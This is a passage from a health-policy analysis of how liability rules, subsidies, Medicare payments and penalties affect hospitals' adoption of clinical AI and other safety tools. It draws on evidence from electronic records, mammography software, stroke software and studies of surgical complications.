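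The proposal builds on a brief that the AMA published shortly before. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued in the brief that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticised indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle which party covers the other's losses.

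The AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in this position, but part of its argument is sound. A physician may be unable to tell that software based its recommendation on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results. The developer and the hospital are better able to find such faults before they hurt anybody, and they have more reason to look if they pay for the harm. A developer would pass some of the expected cost on to hospitals through a higher price, but one with an accurate product would have less to pass on and could undercut its rivals.

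The case for the shield is weaker when the doctor could have caught the error. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk. This gives busy doctors a reason to check, which a broad shield would weaken. Much would depend on what a legislature meant by using a product "as intended". If the phrase includes checking the output, the shield is narrow and fairly harmless.

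The rule on compulsory use could discourage hospitals from adopting safety tools. A hospital that required its radiologists to use the software would become responsible for the software's mistakes, while one that bought nothing would avoid that responsibility and would rarely be liable for the errors the software could have prevented. For the rule to encourage safety, courts would also have to hold hospitals responsible for failing to use a tool of proven value.

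Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform. AdvaMed is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Public money for electronic records

Congress chose to subsidise electronic health records in 2009, when most American hospitals still kept paper ones. The HITECH Act offered hospitals and doctors payments, eventually totalling more than $30 billion, for adopting electronic records and using them in ways the government specified. Medicare's payments to hospitals began in 2011 and shrank over four years. From 2015, Medicare reduced the rates it paid to hospitals that still did not meet the requirements.

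*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) had an unusually good comparison group, because general hospitals that treat short-term illness could receive the Act's money but psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals could not.

| Average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | Before the payments (2008–2010) | After they began (2011–2015) |
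|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 percentage points | 14.2 percentage points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but by about 8 percentage points a year more among the eligible hospitals, or roughly 40 points over five years. General hospitals differ from psychiatric ones and might have pulled ahead anyway as the software improved, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given its size. The programme also included penalties from the start, so the figures show the combined effect of the subsidy and the threat of penalties.

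Getting hospitals to install software does not guarantee that it will prevent errors. One purpose of electronic records was to warn doctors who were about to prescribe a dangerous drug or dose. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used results from a test in which hospital staff enter unsafe orders for imaginary patients. The average hospital's system caught 54% of these orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018, so about a third still went through without a warning after nearly a decade and heavy public spending.

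There is some evidence that real patients benefited. Furukawa, Spector and colleagues (2017) found lower odds of harm from drugs in hospitals that had adopted the medication functions the programme called for (*Meaningful use of health information technology and declines in in-hospital adverse drug events*). But hospitals that adopt such functions early may be safer in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one for adoption. Congress paid for certified software and specified uses of it, and a hospital could collect full payment without showing that it harmed fewer patients.

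### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

England has tried the same approach with clinical AI. In 2023 the government announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to help hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) use software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The programme covered 66 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, working in 12 regional networks. The funding averaged about £320,000 per trust.

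*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (2025), a study led by University College London, reports that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, about 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the software with patients. Staff with heavy workloads struggled to find time for the project, the software had to work with old and varied computer systems, and some clinicians were sceptical of it. Trusts did better when they had dedicated project managers.

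This shows that money for the product can arrive long before patients benefit. If a grant pays for a licence from the day the hospital signs the contract, and the software sits unused for ten months, most of the first year's money has been spent before anyone uses it. The grants were not necessarily a mistake, since 43 trusts did get the software running and there was no unfunded group to compare them with.

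### Why a single grant runs out

A one-time grant also suits software poorly, because the cost recurs every year. Suppose the government gives the hospital in the basic example $200,000 to cover the first year. The hospital comes out $100,000 ahead that year, because it still saves that much on errors. In each later year it pays $200,000 to save $100,000. It therefore gains most by taking the grant and cancelling the licence after twelve months, and insurers and patients then lose the other $900,000 a year in benefits.

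To keep the tool running, the government has to cover the hospital's $100,000 gap every year. If the grant instead required the hospital to keep the tool for five years, the hospital would refuse it, because it would gain $100,000 in one year and lose $100,000 in each of the other four.

Hospitals kept paying for electronic records after the subsidy ended because going back to paper would have been very expensive once their daily work relied on the new system, and because Medicare's penalties continued. A tool that checks scans in the background is much easier to switch off than a records system.

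A yearly subsidy of $100,000 gives this hospital the same income as the payment of $10 a scan. But the subsidy doesn't grow when the hospital runs more scans through the software, so it creates no reason for overuse. Like the payment, it doesn't depend on whether radiologists act on the results, and someone still has to work out the right amount for each hospital.

One-time grants make more sense for costs that come only once, such as connecting the software to old computer systems or retraining staff. They could matter most for rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, which, as Bettelheim points out, may lack both the capital and the staff to adopt AI. A grant can supply the capital, but the hospital will still have to pay the staff after the grant runs out.

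## Does paying per use spread tools that reduce errors?

Hospitals installed electronic records quickly once Congress paid for them, but the systems still missed about a third of dangerous drug orders. Paying for each use of clinical AI could likewise spread tools that miss many errors. The payment will make patients safer only if it leads hospitals to use a tool they would not otherwise have used and that tool prevents errors.

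Let r be the payment per use and e the number of errors the tool prevents per use. Let U₀ be the share of scans that hospitals would run through the tool without the payment, and U₁ the share with it. Insurers pay for every use, including those that would have happened anyway, so

cost to insurers per extra error prevented = rU₁ / e(U₁ − U₀)

The tool in the basic example prevents 20 errors in 10,000 scans, so e is 0.002. Suppose insurers offer $20 a scan to 100 hospitals of that size, and 60 of them use the tool. Insurers then pay $12 million a year. If 20 of the 60 would have bought the tool anyway, the payment prevents 800 extra errors at $15,000 each. If 50 would have bought it anyway, the payment prevents only 200 extra errors at $60,000 each, which is more than the $50,000 of harm an error does. If e is zero, the payment prevents no errors, however many hospitals adopt the tool because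 of it.

### Fifteen years of paying for mammography software

Medicare has paid for computer-aided detection (CAD) longer than for any other such software. CAD is an older technology that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress required Medicare to cover it, CMS raised the payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

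In the mid-2010s, Medicare paid roughly $7 per mammogram for computer-aided detection (CAD), and many private insurers paid more than $20. An imaging centre that screened 5,000 Medicare patients and 5,000 privately insured patients a year would have collected about $135,000 annually for using CAD, whether or not the software found anything.

The timing suggests payment drove much of the growth, but imaging centres were also replacing film with digital mammography in those years. CAD is easier to use with digital images because nobody has to scan film first, so some of the growth would probably have happened without the extra money.

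The evidence on accuracy is clearer. In 2007, researchers in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from ordinary practice at 43 centres. Seven of the centres adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whose mammograms the radiologist flagged) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers after adoption, the rise could easily have been chance. Specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The seven centres found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms after adoption, compared with 4.15 before. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

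The consortium's 2015 study addressed two possible objections, that many of the earlier mammograms were on film and that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, and excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference to the results. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

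Some of the radiologists worked both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used CAD for nearly nine in ten of their mammograms and the rest may have been unusual. But CAD could plausibly have lowered their sensitivity, because in an earlier experiment radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality when the software had failed to mark it.

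CAD had looked much better in the laboratory, where researchers tested whether it could mark cancers in selected sets of mammograms. In screening clinics, where nearly all women are healthy, radiologists had to dismiss close to 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. A test that counted only the cancers marked would not have shown this problem.

CAD cost more than $400 million a year nationally, according to the 2015 study. Medicare spent $163 million on CAD fees and about $115 million more on the extra tests and treatment that followed, according to an analysis reported in The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists. Much of that treatment was for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous.

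### What happened when the evidence turned

If centres had bought CAD because they believed it found more cancers, some should have dropped it after 2007. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) tested whether they did, using surveys of randomly chosen centres. Among centres with digital mammography, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Insurers were still paying for CAD throughout this period, which may be why centres kept using it, but habit and fear of missing a cancer could also explain it.

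In 2017 Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD and included it in the payment for the mammogram. If the extra payment had been keeping CAD in use, use should have fallen, but neither the claims nor the three surveys can show whether it did. The new billing codes covered a mammogram with or without CAD, so claims no longer recorded whether the radiologist had used it. The surveys had ended in March 2016.

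A centre that had already bought CAD software also had little reason to switch it off, so even if use had stayed high, that wouldn't prove that centres would have bought it without the payment.

### Current AI does better at the same task

These results don't describe the mammography software sold today. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas.

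Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists had also found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These cancers are the closest measure of what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

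The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without. So AI screening found about 77 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the rest of these extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity is welcome, but it overstates how many harmful misses the AI prevented.

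American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the trial doesn't measure how much AI would help them. It also doesn't show that every product on the American market works. Even so, Medicare's payments have fit the evidence poorly. Medicare paid extra for CAD for about fifteen years while evidence against it accumulated, and it pays nothing extra for mammography AI now that a large randomised trial supports the technology. Providers such as RadNet charge patients instead.

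### What insurance claims show

Mammography CAD spread unusually widely. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to newer AI. The codes covered 16 kinds of service and appeared in about 91,500 claims. Nearly three-quarters of those claims were for coronary blood-flow analysis, which HeartFlow sells. Twelve services had fewer than 1,000 claims each, and two had none.

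Those counts are now out of date, and most of the codes were only about a year old at the time. But the four most-used services allow a rough check on whether use rises with price. The private rates below are medians from one insurer, Anthem, in California and New York.

| Service | Code in effect since | Claims | National Medicare rate | Private rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary blood flow | 2018 | 67,306 | $930 | $910 |
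| Diabetic eye disease | 2021 | 15,097 | $45 | $128 |
| Coronary plaque | 2021 | 4,459 | None | $693 |
| Liver MRI | 2021 | 2,428 | None | $372 |

Among the three services whose codes began in January 2021, the cheapest had by far the most claims. It was also the only one with a national Medicare rate, so a dependable payment may matter more to buyers than a large one. The comparison is crude, however, because millions of Americans with diabetes need regular eye tests, while far fewer patients have a CT scan of their coronary arteries.

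Wu and colleagues also found that AI use was much more likely in wealthier areas, in cities and near academic medical centres. Within Medicare, use of HeartFlow's service grew 11-fold from 2018 to 2022, but it too remained concentrated among a few well-resourced hospitals and heart specialists.

Wu and colleagues left out codes that also cover other products, including the code for mammography CAD, to be sure they were counting AI. Radiologists were reading roughly 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD, according to figures from the 2015 consortium study. Claims also omit software that a hospital buys and never bills for. They can be used to show where payment reached hospitals, but not to compare the spread of paid and unpaid tools.

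Later, larger data from Medicare show a steep rise in the use of AI, but payment does not explain all of it. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the consulting and law firm Manatt, counted 2,582 Medicare patients who received AI-enabled services in 2018 and 104,769 in 2023, a 40-fold increase. A Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads electrocardiograms inflated the 2023 total. The billing code for this software took effect only in January 2023, yet the software became the second most-used AI service of the whole period, and research drove much of that use.

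Medicare also doesn't pay every claim. AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes an analysis of 23 AI services that radiologists billed to Medicare between 2018 and 2023. If Medicare turns down two claims in three, a service with an official rate of $900 brings in about $300 per claim on average. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should use the lower figure, and a study that uses the official rate will overstate the incentive.

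### Stroke software and the add-on payment

The case for payment is stronger for software that detects a blocked large vessel in the brain, because there is some evidence that it helps. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated before one hospital introduced Viz LVO with 138 treated afterwards. In the later group, doctors began removing the clot sooner after patients arrived. One of the researchers worked for the vendor, and the hospital may have improved its stroke care in other ways over the four years studied. But a randomised trial at four large stroke centres also found that patients reached treatment sooner with such software. It is harder to establish whether they recovered better.

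In October 2020 Medicare began paying hospitals an add-on for using AI stroke software with inpatients. Hospitals could bill up to $1,040 per use of Viz LVO, according to AuntMinnie's *How AI can flag critical imaging results for priority review and treatments*. Vizient, a company that negotiates purchases for hospitals, had 63 members using the billing code in the last quarter of 2020 and 130 in the second quarter of 2021, according to AuntMinnie's *Reimbursement drives adoption of AI software for stroke*.

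Casey Pelzl of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute and colleagues followed the same code for longer in a June 2026 study in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, which AuntMinnie's *Hospital resources tied to AI adoption for stroke detection* summarises. They examined 2,116 inpatient stroke cases among Medicare patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs, at 1,076 hospitals from October 2020 to December 2023. *Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption* (Iversen, 2026) reports that hospitals billed for AI in 14.8% of the cases overall and 21% in 2022, the peak year. Billing fell in 2023 as the temporary code began to phase out.

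Billing for AI did not vary significantly with the patient's stroke severity, age, sex or race. But the odds of billing were 1.5 times as high at comprehensive stroke centres, which handle the most complex cases, as at other hospitals. If other hospitals billed for AI in 15% of cases, this would mean about 21% at these centres. Billing was most common in hospitals with at least 1,000 beds.

The odds were twice as high in the Stroke Belt, a group of mostly southeastern states where strokes are unusually common. This complicates the conclusion that access has little to do with need, because hospitals that see many strokes have more use for the software. Some of the difference between places may therefore reflect their populations' needs, even if the severity of a patient's stroke doesn't affect access.

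Accounts of the study disagree about whether hospitals in poorer areas are less likely to bill for AI. Iversen reports that hospitals serving more deprived communities were significantly less likely to do so, while Yesil (2026), in *Hospitals Drive Medicare AI Billing for Stroke Care*, reports no significant association with deprivation. Both could be right if poorer areas have fewer large stroke centres and the gap shrinks once the analysis adjusts for that.

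Even at its peak, hospitals billed for an add-on worth up to $1,040 in only about one in five eligible cases. One reason may be the payment rule, since a hospital gets no add-on if the stay costs less than its packaged payment. Another may be that smaller hospitals lack the systems and staff to fit the software into their work. Hospitals can collect a payment per use only after solving that problem, so it favours those that are already well equipped.

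The billing figures also can't show how much the add-on increased actual use. The code began at the same time as the payment, so claims contain no earlier period for comparison. A hospital that already had the software would appear in the data as a new user when it started billing. In 2023, a hospital could stop billing but keep using the software, and it would then appear to have stopped using it. Asking hospitals directly avoids both errors. Buonafede, Adu-Kyei and colleagues did this in *Assessing Real-world Artificial Intelligence Use Among United States Stroke Centers*, an electronic survey of hospitals that treat strokes.

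### Tools that spread without a payment of their own

Medicare does not pay separately for AI scribes, or ambient scribes. Yet in a February letter to the health secretary, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) counts them among the most widely adopted AI tools in clinical care. Early findings suggest that they reduce burnout and mental strain among clinicians, but evidence that they save time is limited.

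Scribes can earn money through the existing fees for visits, so the fact that hospitals bought them without separate payment is weaker evidence against such payment than it first seems. If the extra $1,004 a month that Pennic reported for each doctor came from the same number of visits, a scribe costing less than that would pay for itself even if it saved no time. For a group of 100 doctors, the increase would be about $1.2 million a year.

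Other changes may explain some of the rise, but it illustrates how fee-for-service can pay for software that has no billing code.

Bettelheim reported that health systems put administrative AI first, a finding that also comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center. The centre's letter adds that many developers also prioritise administrative tools, such as software that optimises billing. The centre draws on research and interviews, and doesn't measure how much money this preference diverts from clinical tools.

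Billing software can even reverse the wrong-pocket problem. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 for a tool that brings in $300,000 more from insurers for the same care. The hospital nets $100,000 and insurers lose $300,000, so together they are $200,000 worse off. In the buying condition set out earlier, the total benefit B is zero, but the hospital's gain still exceeds its cost. Real tools rarely have zero benefit, since some also save clerical labour or help doctors charge correctly for work they had failed to record.

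Similar problems arise when both hospitals and insurers automate. *Administrative AI* (2026), by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), draws on a January workshop about billing and prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care in advance. AI can reduce what an organisation spends on handling each request. But organisations are reporting more transactions and higher costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*. If software halves the cost of sending a request and hospitals send three times as many, hospitals spend 50% more on requests and insurers have three times as many to answer.

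Scribes and billing software therefore show that a tool can spread without its own payment if the buyer gets a return in some other way, but not that hospitals would buy a safety tool that mostly benefits patients. Anaesthesia monitors are closer to that case, though professional standards and insurers' discounts pushed hospitals and doctors to adopt them.

### Does payment cause adoption, or follow it?

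Use of CAD, coronary blood-flow analysis and stroke software grew after Medicare began to pay for them or raised its payment. Payment probably caused some of that growth, but tools that qualify for payment also differ from other tools in ways that would help them sell.

Developers have to apply to CMS for payment, which takes money and evidence, and they are more likely to apply when they expect strong demand. CMS then chooses among them. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reported that, over five years, CMS had considered eight of the more than 200 radiology AI products with FDA authorisation and agreed to pay for six. Comparing those six with the other authorised products would mix the effect of payment with the effects of whatever led developers to apply and CMS to approve them.

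CMS rejected the other two in 2022: Rapid ASPECTS, which scores brain damage on stroke patients' scans, and an Aidoc product that flags blood clots in the lungs. They would make a fairer comparison because their developers also sought payment, but two products are too few to support a general conclusion.

Widespread use can also lead to payment. A record of use helps a service move from a temporary billing code to a permanent one, so a tool that hospitals already like is more likely to get dependable payment later. Tools with permanent codes will therefore be more popular than tools with temporary ones, even if payment has no effect on use.

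The same kind of selection affects studies of error rates. Large stroke centres adopt AI sooner than small hospitals, and they may also treat patients faster because they have specialist staff. In a simple comparison, the benefits of those staff would appear to come from the software. If hospitals use a tool mainly on their most difficult scans, a good tool looks useless.

### A test that would settle it

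The start and end of an add-on payment each provide a natural experiment. Researchers could measure use for two years before the payment and two years after it, and compare eligible with ineligible hospitals, as Adler-Milstein and Jha did for electronic records.

If use rose from 10% to 40% of cases at eligible hospitals and from 10% to 25% at the others, the payment would account for 15 percentage points of the rise. The remaining 15 points would have come anyway, as the software improved or became better known. A before-and-after comparison at eligible hospitals alone would have doubled the estimated effect to 30 points.

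Ineligible hospitals that would make a good comparison group are hard to find. Small rural hospitals outside Medicare's packaged payment system are an obvious choice, but they differ greatly from the large centres that adopt AI first. CMS could create a much better comparison by starting a payment in randomly chosen regions a year or two before it starts elsewhere.

Researchers would also need a record of use that doesn't depend on billing. Vendors' logs of when the software analysed a scan could supply one. CMS could also require hospitals to keep reporting a code after its payment ends. If it had done so for CAD in 2017, researchers would now have nearly a decade of evidence on what happens when Medicare stops paying separately for software.

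The add-on payment for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage has only just begun, so there is time to collect logs now and see whether hospitals renew their licences after the payment ends. If they do, the tool may be worth its price to them without the add-on. But a cancelled licence, like a refusal to buy, wouldn't show whether the tool was useful.

To measure whether the payment reduced errors, researchers would need independent radiologists to review scans from both groups of hospitals without knowing which group received it. For stroke, they could also compare how long patients waited for treatment and how disabled they were three months later. The samples would have to be very large. In 2007 the consortium's researchers estimated that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

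Medicare pays for enough scans to make a study of that size possible. The study could be expensive, but insurers were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD without knowing whether it worked. A $20 million study would have cost less than three weeks of those payments.

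## Do hospitals save money when they prevent errors?

If preventing errors saved hospitals enough money, they would buy good safety tools even if no one paid them for each use. The $5,000 that the hospital in the basic example saves on each prevented error is an invented figure. The best real figures come from surgery, where researchers have compared what hospitals earn on patients with and without complications such as infections, strokes and blood clots. Some of these complications are unavoidable, but many are the kind of harm that safety tools aim to prevent.

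### How a complication changes revenue and cost

A patient with a complication stays longer and needs more drugs, tests and nursing, so the hospital's costs rise whoever is paying. Whether its revenue also rises depends on the type of payment. Medicare's packaged payment sometimes rises with a complication, but a capitation payment never does. Insurers that pay by the day cover every extra day. Uninsured patients owe the extra charges, and many can't pay them.

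An estimate of how preventing errors would affect a hospital's finances must exclude the costs that prevention wouldn't change. Variable costs, such as supplies and staffing, depend on the number of patients and the care they need, while fixed costs, such as buildings and maintenance, do not. Revenue minus variable cost is called the contribution margin because it is what a patient contributes towards fixed costs.

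Suppose a complication adds $20,000 in revenue and $15,000 in variable costs, and the hospital's accountants also assign $10,000 of building costs to the patient's extra days in the hospital. The full accounts show a $5,000 loss on the complication. But preventing it would leave the hospital $5,000 poorer, because the building would cost the same either way.

Hospital managers usually look at contribution margin for this reason, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Postsurgical complications may reward hospitals financially*. Contribution margin is the right measure for a hospital with spare beds that is deciding what to buy this year. But over a decade, the hospital could close a ward and avoid some of its fixed costs.

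### Twelve hospitals in the South

*Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen, Lane and colleagues, 2013) used the accounts of a nonprofit system of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. It examined 34,256 surgical stays from 2010, covering nine common types of operation and ten major complications. Patients had at least one of these complications in 1,820 stays, or 5.3%.

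| Payer | Contribution margin without complications | With complications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |
| All patients | $7,642 | $15,726 | +$8,084 |

Medicaid covered 4% of the patients and another 6% paid for themselves. In both groups, the hospitals' contribution margin was significantly lower when a patient had a complication.

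The difference between payers comes mainly from revenue. 2 Minute Medicine's *Reducing surgical complications may increase costs* (2013) reports that a complication raised the hospitals' variable cost by $22,298 on average. If the increase was the same for every payer, private insurers must have paid about $61,000 more for a patient with a complication, nearly three times the extra variable cost, and Medicare about $24,000 more, slightly above the extra cost.

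Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt argued in an editorial that Medicare might be the smarter payer, since its packaged payments had largely kept it from rewarding hospitals for avoidable mistakes. He also noted that Medicaid didn't cover even the variable costs of treating its patients (PNHP's *Public and private payment of hospital complications* reprints the passage). Hospitals that mostly treat Medicaid and uninsured patients might therefore gain by preventing complications, as Eappen and colleagues acknowledged.

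### Full beds and fixed costs

A prevented complication also frees a bed. Eappen and colleagues assumed that the bed would stay empty, because most American hospitals have substantial unused capacity. *Why surgical complications may actually hurt profits despite what you've just read* (2013), a post on a blog about hospital infections, objected that patients with complications stayed a median of 11 days longer, and that busy surgical hospitals were unlikely to leave a bed empty that long. It argued that the result would disappear if just one more patient used the bed.

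The study's figures support this objection for the average patient. Hospitals lost $8,084 in margin for each complication they prevented, and one more patient without complications would have brought in $7,642. With two more such patients, the hospital would have come out about $7,200 ahead. The objection is weaker for private insurance, because replacing the $39,017 in lost margin would take more than two additional privately insured patients.

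Krupka, Sandberg and Weeks had reached a similar conclusion in *The impact on hospitals of reducing surgical complications...* (2012). They found that a programme to reduce complications would lose money for a hospital whose surgical volume was not growing. A growing hospital could gain if it also shortened the stays of patients without complications. They advised hospitals with little prospect of growth to negotiate a share of the insurers' savings before starting.

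Later studies seem to contradict Eappen and colleagues by finding that hospitals lose money on complications. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade news site, describes an analysis of 5,120 surgical cases at the University of Michigan from 2008 to 2015. Patients with complications cost the hospital $19,626 more and brought in $18,497 more. The researchers attributed the conflict to fixed costs, which they had counted but which contribution margin, the measure Eappen and colleagues used, leaves out.

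*Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues* analyzed 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020. It matched each of the 2,636 patients with complications to a similar patient without them, because sicker patients cost more even without complications. Complications added $15,217 in payments and $20,223 in costs. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* compared 50 matched pairs of patients who had part of the colon removed, and treated all of them as Medicare patients. Complications added $12,108 in payments and $26,351 in costs.

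These costs include fixed costs such as buildings and equipment, so the results don't show whether prevention saves the hospital money. A complication is profitable in the short run if the extra payment exceeds the variable part of the extra cost. The last column below gives the share of the extra cost that would have to be variable for the hospital to break even.

| Data | Extra payment | Extra cost, including fixed costs | Break-even variable share |
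|---|---|---|---|
| 12 southern hospitals, all payers | $30,500 | $37,917 | 80% |
| University of Michigan, all payers | $18,497 | $19,626 | 94% |
| Medicare claims, five types of surgery | $15,217 | $20,223 | 75% |
| Open colectomy at Medicare rates | $12,108 | $26,351 | 46% |

At the southern hospitals, 59% of the extra cost was variable. If the same share applied elsewhere, complications would have raised the contribution margin in the first three rows, by about $3,300 a patient in the Medicare claims. Only in the colectomy study would prevention have paid for itself if the freed bed stayed empty. The studies therefore differ less in their facts than in which costs they count as avoidable. A salaried nurse costs the same this month whether or not a patient gets an infection, so 59% may be too high for a short period and too low for a long one.

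### Medicare stops paying for some complications

Congress tried to make complications less profitable. From October 2008, eight complications, including certain infections, falls and pressure ulcers, could no longer move a Medicare stay into a higher-paying group.

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, tested the effect of nonpayment in 398 hospitals or health systems, using data from January 2006 to March 2011. They compared two infections that the policy targeted, bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from catheters, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not target. All three were already becoming less common before 2008. After the policy began, the rate of bloodstream infections was 1.00 times the rate expected from those trends, compared with 1.03 times for urinary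 infections and 0.99 times for pneumonia. None of these differed significantly from no change. Hospitals with many Medicare patients responded no more than the others.

*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) found, by contrast, that the trend in bloodstream infections improved by 11% after the policy began and the trend in urinary infections by 10%. Falls with injury and severe pressure ulcers showed no such improvement. The study had a larger sample than Lee and colleagues, with 699 hospitals reporting bloodstream infections and 601 reporting urinary ones, but it had only nine months of infection data from before the policy, against their nearly three years. Infections seemed to rise slightly in those nine months, perhaps by chance, which made the later fall look like a sharper change. The study also had no comparison with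 an infection the policy didn't target. Intensive care units were changing their practice in those years anyway, after a project in Michigan had cut bloodstream infections by up to 66%.

Waters and colleagues suggest that infections responded to non-payment because hospitals already had proven ways to prevent them, while the methods for preventing falls were much weaker. If that is right, a financial penalty works better once an effective tool exists. The failure of non-payment in 2008 would then be a poor guide to how well it could encourage hospitals to adopt a safety tool with good trial evidence.

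The money at stake was also tiny. *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012) cites a 2009 estimate by Peter McNair and colleagues that non-payment for six conditions would cost hospitals about $1.1 million a year nationwide, or about $340 for each of some 3,200 hospitals. The loss is small partly because a patient with an infection often has other serious diagnoses, any of which can keep the stay in the higher-paying group.

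Hospitals could also avoid the loss by changing what they wrote on the bill. Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues found that billing for both kinds of infection dropped as soon as the policy took effect, and warned that the drop might reflect changes in coding rather than fewer infections. Lee and colleagues used infection reports instead of bills and saw no such drop.

### Penalising the worst quarter

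In October 2014 Medicare began imposing its 1% penalty on the worst quarter of hospitals. The penalty cost an average-sized hospital about $340,000 a year, much more than had been at stake before.

Hospitals just on either side of the cut-off are nearly alike except that one group pays the penalty, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers used it to study the first year of penalties, with data on more than 15 million Medicare hospital episodes at 3,238 hospitals. They estimated that a penalty reduced the targeted complications by 0.16 per 1,000 episodes, against a rate of 2.72 at penalised hospitals. This could easily have been chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.53 to an increase of 0.20. Readmissions and deaths didn't change significantly either.

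A reduction of 0.53 would be nearly a fifth, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. It also measures only the effect of having paid a penalty. Hospitals on both sides of the cut-off face the threat of one, and that threat could have led all of them to improve.

Other studies tested whether the threat of a penalty reduced complications. University of Michigan researchers used clinical records from Michigan hospitals, where complications fell from 61.7 per 1,000 discharges before CMS announced the programme in 2013 to 58.7 afterwards. The rate had already been falling at the same pace before the announcement (Advisory Board, 2019). *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after hysterectomies and colon surgery, which count towards the penalty, with infections after operations that don't. The programme had no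 significant effect, though the data ended in September 2015, less than a year after the first penalties.

The scoring gives hospitals a weak reason to invest in any one tool. CMS averages six scores, five for infections and one for a group of other safety events (*Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*), so a tool that improves one score changes the average by only a sixth of that improvement. Kyle Sheetz, who led the Michigan study, points out that preventing falls may have nothing to do with preventing bloodstream infections, so a hospital needs a separate strategy for each (U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*).

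The scores are also noisy. The American Hospital Association (2018) likened the penalty to a game of chance for many hospitals. The association represents the hospitals that pay the penalty, but independent work supports part of its complaint. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021) found in *Measurement matters* that CMS's frequent changes to the scoring cost hospitals millions of dollars. If a hospital can't predict its score, it can't be sure that a tool will improve it.

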